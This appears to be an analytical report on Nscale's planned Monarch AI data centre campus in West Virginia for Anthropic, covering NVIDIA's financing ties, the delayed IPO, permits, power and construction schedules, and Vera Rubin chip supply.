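NVIDIA would sell Nscale the racks for Monarch, and it has also helped fund Nscale's expansion. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that NVIDIA invested in the $1.1 billion funding round of September 2025. NVIDIA invested again in the $2 billion round of March 2026. The outlet that published 李's article put NVIDIA's stake at more than 5% in September.

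Nscale agreed on a larger investment that month, more than $3 billion of convertible financing, which is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Early in the talks, The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that NVIDIA might provide about $2 billion and that the investment firm Third Point might lead another $1.5 billion. The first public prospectus disclosed only $1 billion from NVIDIA, but the November amendment lists NVIDIA's commitment as $2 billion.

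After the listing, NVIDIA would be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares, according to Rijo. It could then own more of Nscale without gaining more control.

NVIDIA also supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, 李 reports. Such support reassures landlords who doubt that a young company can pay rent for ten or fifteen years. If Nscale stopped paying, NVIDIA would have to cover some or all of the guaranteed amount. The arrangement leaves Nscale freer to borrow for other things, though it doesn't pay for Monarch directly, since Nscale means to own that site.

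There is a reasonable case for these ties. Makers of expensive equipment have long helped customers finance their purchases, and NVIDIA can judge better than a bank whether a neocloud can install its racks. Its support also helps smaller companies compete with Microsoft and Google, which would otherwise own even more of the world's AI computing. Anthropic benefits from having more suppliers to choose from.

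NVIDIA's $2 billion investment in Nscale is a fifteenth of what Monarch's first building needs, and Anthropic's payments would have to repay most of the rest. Only part of the money would therefore be open to the usual criticism that the financing is circular because NVIDIA invests in Nscale, Nscale buys NVIDIA's chips, and the purchase then appears as demand for those chips.

NVIDIA's investment is still poor evidence that Nscale is a sound business, because NVIDIA could lose it all and make money overall from chip sales. The first building's share of the planned chip cost is about $16 billion. If half of that were profit, NVIDIA would earn $8 billion, nearly three times its convertible investment and lease support combined. An investor who sold nothing to Nscale would need much more confidence in the company to take the same risk.

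These ties would also concentrate losses in a downturn. If demand for AI computing fell, NVIDIA would sell fewer chips, its Nscale shares would lose value, and landlords might call on its guarantees, all at about the same time. Nscale would then lose its main supporter when it needed help.

According to Dina, Nscale warns in its prospectus that NVIDIA has no duty to give it priority, lower prices or early access to new products. 李 notes a further warning that close ties with NVIDIA do not remove supply-chain risks and that the newest chips could arrive late. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the special status that the title "Global Flagship Deployment Partner" suggested in March.

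Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's chief executive, on the day Nscale filed the amendment, made NVIDIA's future support less certain. Dina cites a report in The Information that venture investors and founders expect NVIDIA to make fewer deals as a result, and that deals at Nscale depend on NVIDIA keeping up its pace of dealmaking.

### The postponed share listing

Nscale began preparing to sell shares to the public before it announced Monarch. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 17 February 2026, a month before the Microsoft letter, according to Rijo. It filed the public version on 18 September, for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. The filing left the share price and the number of shares blank.

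Nscale's IPO plan ran into trouble in the autumn. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, linked the risk to Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton. Dobler (2026), in *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027*, wrote that by 10 November the Telegraph was reporting that Nscale might wait until 2027.

As of early December, Nscale had not gone public. 东方财富网 reports that the company was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, although the date could change. Its article *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to investors' reduced confidence in AI infrastructure and to obstacles at Nscale's building projects in Britain and Norway. Shares in two other neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell heavily in November.

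Price was another difficulty, because Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion and investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. The lower figure, $16 billion, is above Nscale's March 2026 valuation of $14.6 billion but barely half of what the company has to raise for Anthropic's building.

In August, Nscale was considering a sale of up to $3 billion of shares, which would cover a tenth of the $30 billion cost of that building. The listing matters more because it would help Nscale borrow the rest. Lenders usually want a company to put in some of its own money to absorb the first losses if a project fails. If they provided 80% of the $30 billion, Nscale would need $6 billion from other sources, and the share sale could supply half. Nscale could also raise this money from private investors, a partner in the campus or advance payments from Anthropic, though probably on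 less favourable terms.

Nscale has less time to arrange this than it expected. In November it disclosed that it would need more funding in 2027, after saying earlier that its resources would last at least twelve months. Justin Osofsky, its chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete. If Nscale lists in March, it will have about nine months before the first racks at Monarch are due, and it will have to order many of the chips and much of the electrical equipment well before that deadline.

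## Could the first systems run by late 2027, and what would be running elsewhere?

A first group of racks could run at Monarch by the end of 2027, but the schedule leaves little room for delay. In September 2026 none of the three buildings had started going up, and in November Nscale still had no committed financing for Anthropic's building, which would more likely fill up during 2028. By then, if NVIDIA keeps to its plan, other companies will have been using Vera Rubin systems for a year or more.

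The date for the first systems has not changed since March. *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) still gave the end of 2027 in late August, after Microsoft had left. The date for the power plant may have slipped slightly. BeBeez wrote in March that the first two gigawatts would come online by 2027, while Nscale said in its own releases that week that they would come online by the first half of 2028. BeBeez may have used an older date from AIPCorp or made an error, so this is weak evidence of a delay.

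### The steps to a working first building

| Step | Planned date | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the ground | From spring 2026 | Still in progress on 20 September 2026 |
| Putting up the building | Not announced | About to start on 20 September |
| Air permit for the engines | Not announced | Application in April 2026, then a favourable preliminary review |
| Gas pipeline | April to December 2026 | Work under way, with one state permit pending at last report |
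| Gas engines | September 2026 to August 2027 | On order |
| Financing | Not announced | None committed in November 2026 |
| First racks | Late 2027 | Date unchanged in August 2026 |

*Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) is the latest report from the site. In it, Jason Bechtle, Nscale's site manager, said that crews were continuing with civil work (earthmoving, drainage and roads) and "nearing the point where we'll be going vertical", which means starting on the structures. He also said that everything was going well. The report came out about fifteen months before the end of 2027.

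Nscale's web page *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia* describes 1.38 gigawatts of computing capacity as "currently under construction", which is accurate only if levelling the ground counts as construction. The figure equals three 460-megawatt buildings, so it includes two that have no signed customer.

Work on the power plant's site started early. The state issued a permit for an 80.8-acre pad for the engines in March 2026, two months after the application, according to measuredai. The state's July order, which stopped earthmoving in another part of the site, may have slowed the project, but in September Bechtle was not reporting a delay.

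### The air permit

Nscale needs an air permit to run the engines, and may need one to install them. Measuredai reports that the plant counts as a major source of air pollution under a federal programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. The programme generally requires a company to have its final permit before it builds the equipment that will pollute, though it can usually clear and level the land first. Nscale can probably put up the computer halls too, since they emit nothing themselves.

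The regulator has up to a year to decide once it has a complete application. Nscale applied on 20 April 2026, so a decision could come as late as April 2027, or later if the state found the original application incomplete. A refusal is unlikely because the preliminary review was favourable and the state wants the project. But a permit in April 2027 would leave only eight months to install, connect and test the first engines before the end of the year, and opponents could appeal.

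### Gas and engines

measuredai calls the engines the "long-pole item", meaning the one that decides how long everything else takes. That may be right for the whole campus, but Anthropic's building needs only a third of them. Caterpillar's order of 2 gigawatts comes to 800 engines over twelve months, or about 67 a month if they arrive at a steady rate. One wing needs 72 engines, slightly more than a month's deliveries. All 288 engines for the first building would be there by the middle of January 2027, and a three-month delay would only push that to April.

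Speed was the reason for using so many small engines. The Information reported in March that standard power equipment has waiting lists of several years, and Nscale's senior adviser Stu Pann described the Caterpillar units as "small and fast to deploy". But using so many means a lot of repetitive installation work. To have 800 engines running by the end of June 2028, crews that started in July 2027 would need to finish about three every working day. Nscale has little reason to work at that pace until it has customers for the other two buildings.

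The gas line's schedule has more slack. Hope Gas has to lay 30 miles of pipe between April and December 2026, a little over three miles a month. The newsletter measuredai reported that work began in April, but also that the state had not yet taken final action on a permit covering 556.5 acres of disturbed ground along the route. Even if the line were six months late, gas would arrive by the middle of 2027, in time to test the engines before the first racks arrive. The Information reported that Nscale would tap two nearby pipelines, which might help with supply, but only once the line into the campus is finished.

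The timing of the batteries is harder to judge. According to measuredai, battery power was due to start arriving in 2026. An off-grid building can't safely run a large training job without batteries, so a late delivery could delay the customer even if the engines and racks were ready.

### From an empty hall to working racks

Once a hall has power and cooling, technicians flush the liquid loops, wheel in the racks, connect thousands of fibres and run demanding test programs to find weak parts. Nscale's recent record gives a rough idea of how long this would take. According to ServerNews, the company went from 25,000 active GPUs to 50,000 in two and a half months, which is 10,000 a month, or about 140 racks of 72.

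At that pace, with a month for final testing, the deadlines would be:

| To have this running by 31 December 2027 | Installation | Hall ready by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 racks (7,200 GPUs) | about 3 weeks | early November 2027 |
| One wing (about 500 racks) | about 3½ months | mid-August 2027 |
| The whole building (about 2,035 racks) | about 15 months | end of August 2026 |

The last date had passed before building work began. Nscale could install racks faster than this, because those 25,000 GPUs were spread over several smaller sites, while crews in a single large hall can repeat the same job. But it would have to work about five times as fast to fill the building in three months.

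A hundred racks would count as the first systems running, though they would be only 5% of Anthropic's order. To run that many, Nscale needs to finish part of a building within a little over thirteen months of late September 2026. To run a full wing, it would need to do the same work in eleven months.

The building and the air permit will therefore probably determine the schedule. The missing $30 billion could cause a longer delay than either, because Nscale has to order transformers, pumps and chips well before it can use them. Its Texas project shows that late financing need not stop construction. Microsoft signed for that site in October 2025. More than ten months later, on 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced that it had closed a loan of up to $1.85 billion for the equipment there. The same interval after the Anthropic deal would put Monarch's loan in July 2027. That would be late, but possibly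 still in time for a small first batch of racks if NVIDIA was willing to hold them before being paid.

### How quickly others have built

Two well-known AI sites went up faster than Monarch would need to, though both had advantages that Monarch lacks.

The first is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. NVIDIA and xAI said that building the facility and installing its 100,000 GPUs took 122 days, and that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI powered much of the site with gas turbines on trailers while it waited for a larger grid connection. But xAI put the computers in an existing factory, which already had a roof, floors and roads, while Monarch started as undeveloped land.

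The closer comparison is the campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI. Crusoe broke ground in June 2024, and the first GB200 racks arrived in June 2025. In July, about thirteen months after the start, OpenAI said it was running early work on them. Crews at Monarch were already moving earth in April 2026, which leaves about twenty months for the same stages, so late 2027 looks quite comfortable by that standard.

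Abilene, however, could draw its first power from the grid, with on-site gas turbines as support. At Monarch, the engines, batteries and gas line all have to work before any rack can run normally. Trailer-mounted generators could power an early test hall, as they did in Memphis, but they would also need permission, and xAI's turbines led to a long dispute over air permits.

These two projects are also unusually fast ones. They show what a well-financed builder can do, and Nscale does not yet have the financing.

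### The state of Vera Rubin production

NVIDIA has announced several times that Vera Rubin was in production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang said so in January 2026 and again in March. On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would begin in the fall.

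These statements can all be true, because a chip spends months in the factory before it reaches a package, a tray and then a rack. "In production" in January could describe the first of those stages, and the May announcement could describe the last. The only useful date for a buyer is the shipment date, autumn 2026, which is about a year before the first racks are due at Monarch.

Some systems were running earlier. According to measuredai, Microsoft claims to have been the first hyperscaler, one of the handful of very large cloud companies, to power on a Vera Rubin NVL72. Companies typically power on an early unit to check their software and cooling before the large orders arrive. Powering one on is good evidence that the design worked, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA could make thousands.

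NVIDIA says the manufacturing effort spans more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan, and lists about thirty system builders, storage companies and software companies already in full-scale production. Having that many manufacturers protects buyers against trouble at any one assembler, but it doesn't help much with parts that only a few companies can make.

HBM4 memory is one such part. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of it, so Anthropic's building alone needs about 1.2 million stacks. NVIDIA lowered the GPU's listed memory bandwidth, which may have eased supply because stacks too slow for the old specification could pass the new one. If so, customers get somewhat slower machines but are more likely to get them on time.

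Packaging is the other bottleneck. It joins each Rubin GPU's two large chips and eight memory stacks with extremely fine wiring, and few factories can do it at this scale. Every Rubin GPU needs this step, whichever company assembles the rack.

Monarch's late start helps because, by the end of 2027, NVIDIA's suppliers should have had a year to fix early faults and increase output, and the first customers will have found many of the problems that appear only in large installations. A shortage could still hurt Nscale more than Microsoft, since NVIDIA has not promised Nscale priority. Nscale also bears that risk under its contract with Anthropic. According to ServerNews, Anthropic may be able to end the agreement without liability if the GPUs are late, even because of a supply chain delay.

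### What Nscale has delivered so far

Nscale opened its first data centre in Norway in 2025 and was building in more than a dozen places by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO*. By mid-November it had seven active sites and was running about 50,000 of the 461,000 GPUs it had running or under contract.

The company doubled its working GPUs in one autumn, which is impressive for such a young business, but the remaining task is much larger than anything it has done. At 10,000 GPUs a month, activating the remaining 411,000 would take nearly three and a half years, until spring 2030. If its two newest sites use as much power per GPU as the first five, all seven have about 110 megawatts, and Anthropic's building would need four times that at a single site.

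| Site | What Nscale or its partners planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loughton, England | 23,040 GPUs, first by late 2026 and then by early 2027 | No adequate grid power until the 2030s; Microsoft withdrew |
| Narvik, Norway | 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | OpenAI withdrew and Microsoft took over the capacity |
| Ward County, Texas | About 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft | Equipment loan closed in August 2026; believed on track in October |
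| Sines, Portugal | Several stages for Microsoft | Believed on track in October 2026 |

The Narvik target dates from July 2025, when OpenAI announced the project. In November 2026, Nscale's total across all its sites was half that target, so the original plan was already out of reach. The change of customer may explain part of the delay.

Loughton is the clearest failure. The date had already slipped from the last quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, according to a Times article that Wikiwand quotes. Grid officials then told Nscale that they couldn't supply enough power until the 2030s, Wheatley reported in October. Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other power sources. The Times also found that the company boasted of involvement with 50 data centres but listed only 11 on its website.

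Monarch can't fail in quite the same way because it doesn't depend on a grid connection, and Nscale had arranged a supply of engines before it announced the campus. But Loughton suggests that the company is willing to publish an opening date before it has secured everything a site needs. At Monarch, it published one before it had an air permit for the engines, a binding customer contract or the money.

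The problems in Norway are more relevant to Monarch. Wheatley reports that a site there has had cooling-system leaks, regulatory problems and a fire. Leaks are common in new liquid-cooled halls, and Monarch's racks would be cooled entirely by liquid. Nscale will at least have some experience by 2027. Nidhi Chappell, its president of AI infrastructure, who held a similar post at Microsoft, told The Information in March that the company had "the experience and the recipe to scale".

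Nscale's Texas site will be the best test of its ability to deliver before Monarch opens. The company plans about 275 megawatts of IT load there, 60% as much as in Anthropic's building, using both GB300 and Vera Rubin systems. If Nscale gets most of that running by the summer of 2027, its promises for West Virginia will be more credible.

### Where else Vera Rubin will run

Data Center Frontier wrote in the spring that Monarch would be among the largest dedicated AI deployments announced if Nscale delivered it as planned. Monarch would not be the first large site for Vera Rubin, and several customers have plans of a similar size or larger.

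In January 2026, NVIDIA said it expected Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale to be the first cloud companies to deploy Vera Rubin, during 2026. NVIDIA couldn't have been referring to Monarch when it listed Nscale, because Nscale did not yet own the site and no systems are due there until late 2027.

| Deployment | Size | Date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites | Hundreds of thousands of Superchips, with two GPUs each | Planned for future sites; first system already powered on |
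| OpenAI and NVIDIA | First gigawatt of a planned ten | Second half of 2026, under a 2025 letter of intent |
| CoreWeave | Not announced | From the second half of 2026 |
| Nscale, Narvik, for Microsoft | 30,000 GPUs | Agreed in April 2026 |
| Nscale, Ward County, for Microsoft | Part of about 275 MW | Equipment loan closed in August 2026 |
| Nscale, Sines, for Microsoft | Over 66,000 GPUs | Under contract |
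| Nscale, Barstow, for Figure | Up to 100,000 GPUs | Announced in September 2026 |
| Monarch, first building | About 147,000 GPUs | Late 2027 |
| Monarch, all three buildings | About 440,000 GPUs, at the 1.38 GW now advertised | No date for the last building |

Microsoft is the most important rival because it had a place at Monarch and gave it up. Its Fairwater series of very large AI data centres has sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Two hundred thousand Superchips, the least that "hundreds of thousands" could mean, would contain 400,000 GPUs, nearly as many as the full first phase at Monarch. The Superchips would be spread over several sites, so a single building in West Virginia might still be bigger than any one Microsoft installation.

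OpenAI's planned gigawatt would be more than twice the size of Anthropic's building and was due a year earlier. That plan also began as a letter of intent, and Microsoft's experience at Monarch shows how easily such plans change. CoreWeave gave no total, but it has far more experience than Nscale in running large NVIDIA clusters and would start about a year before Monarch.

Anthropic may use Vera Rubin elsewhere first. In November 2025 it announced plans for up to a gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems as part of a partnership with Microsoft and NVIDIA. Monarch would add to that capacity.

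It is less certain which of Nscale's sites will come first. Texas seems likely to get Vera Rubin racks before Monarch, because Nscale already has a loan to buy them, and Narvik could also be earlier. Both would be smaller than Monarch. Anthropic's building would have more than twice as many GPUs as Sines and about five times the Vera Rubin order at Narvik. Monarch can fairly be called Nscale's flagship because it is the company's largest project, but it would be hard to defend calling it the flagship of NVIDIA's global rollout when it opens a year after the first customers and has one building under contract.

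The comparison with other companies would improve if Nscale completed the campus, and Anthropic has some control over whether that happens. According to ServerNews, Anthropic used a contractual right on 29 September to negotiate for the second building, which gave the parties 60 days to agree terms. That period ended on 28 November with no known agreement, though the parties may have extended the talks. Once they sign for the second building, Anthropic has 15 working days to claim the third, and the parties then have another 60 days to negotiate. If they signed for the second at the end of December 2026, the third building might not have a customer until late March 2027. Nscale would then have about fifteen months to finish it by the middle of 2028, when the whole power plant is due.

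### What NVIDIA will be selling by then

NVIDIA plans to have a successor on sale at about the time the first Vera Rubin racks reach Monarch. At its March 2025 conference, it announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four large chips in each package instead of two. The packages go into a new rack called Kyber, which holds its computing boards upright so that more of them fit. NVIDIA called the system NVL576 at the time because it counted each large chip as a GPU. It now counts each package as one GPU, which brings the total to 144.

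| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rubin Ultra in Kyber, as announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 144 |
| Large chips per GPU | 2 | 4 |
| 4-bit inference per GPU | 50 petaflops | about 100 petaflops |
| Power per rack | 227 kW | about 600 kW |
| Current at 50 volts | about 4,500 amperes | 12,000 amperes |
| Current at 800 volts | about 280 amperes | 750 amperes |

Those are early targets that NVIDIA could still lower, and the date could slip. If the targets hold, the newer system would raise the total 4-bit inference speed of a building of Monarch's size by about half. With a tenth of the 460 megawatts set aside for supporting racks, Anthropic's building could power about 690 Kyber racks. They would hold just over 99,000 GPUs, compared with 131,000 Rubin GPUs under the same assumptions, but each Kyber GPU would be twice as fast.

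A hall built for NVL72 racks would need substantial work to take Kyber racks. The total power and heat would be the same, so the engines, main transformers and outdoor coolers could stay. Inside the hall, each rack position would need 2.6 times as much electricity and cooling. At the flow the DSX design calls for, a 600-kilowatt rack needs 15 litres of liquid per second instead of 5.7. It also needs wider pipes, a stronger floor if the rack is much heavier, and equipment to convert the building's alternating current to the 800-volt direct current NVIDIA has chosen for Kyber.

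This would be much cheaper to do at the design stage than in a finished hall. It is probably too late to switch for the first building, since the contract is for Vera Rubin and Anthropic wants the capacity as soon as possible. A proven rack is also a safer choice than a new one for a company opening its first off-grid site.

If Nscale finishes the other two buildings in 2028, customers could reasonably ask for Rubin Ultra instead, and NVIDIA's 2025 plan had another generation, Feynman, arriving that year. However, Bloomberg reported that the talks for the second building still specified Vera Rubin. Nscale could make later systems easier to install by leaving space for 800-volt equipment and fitting larger pipes from the start, at some extra cost. It would need to decide before it orders the electrical equipment, possibly before it knows who will use the third building.
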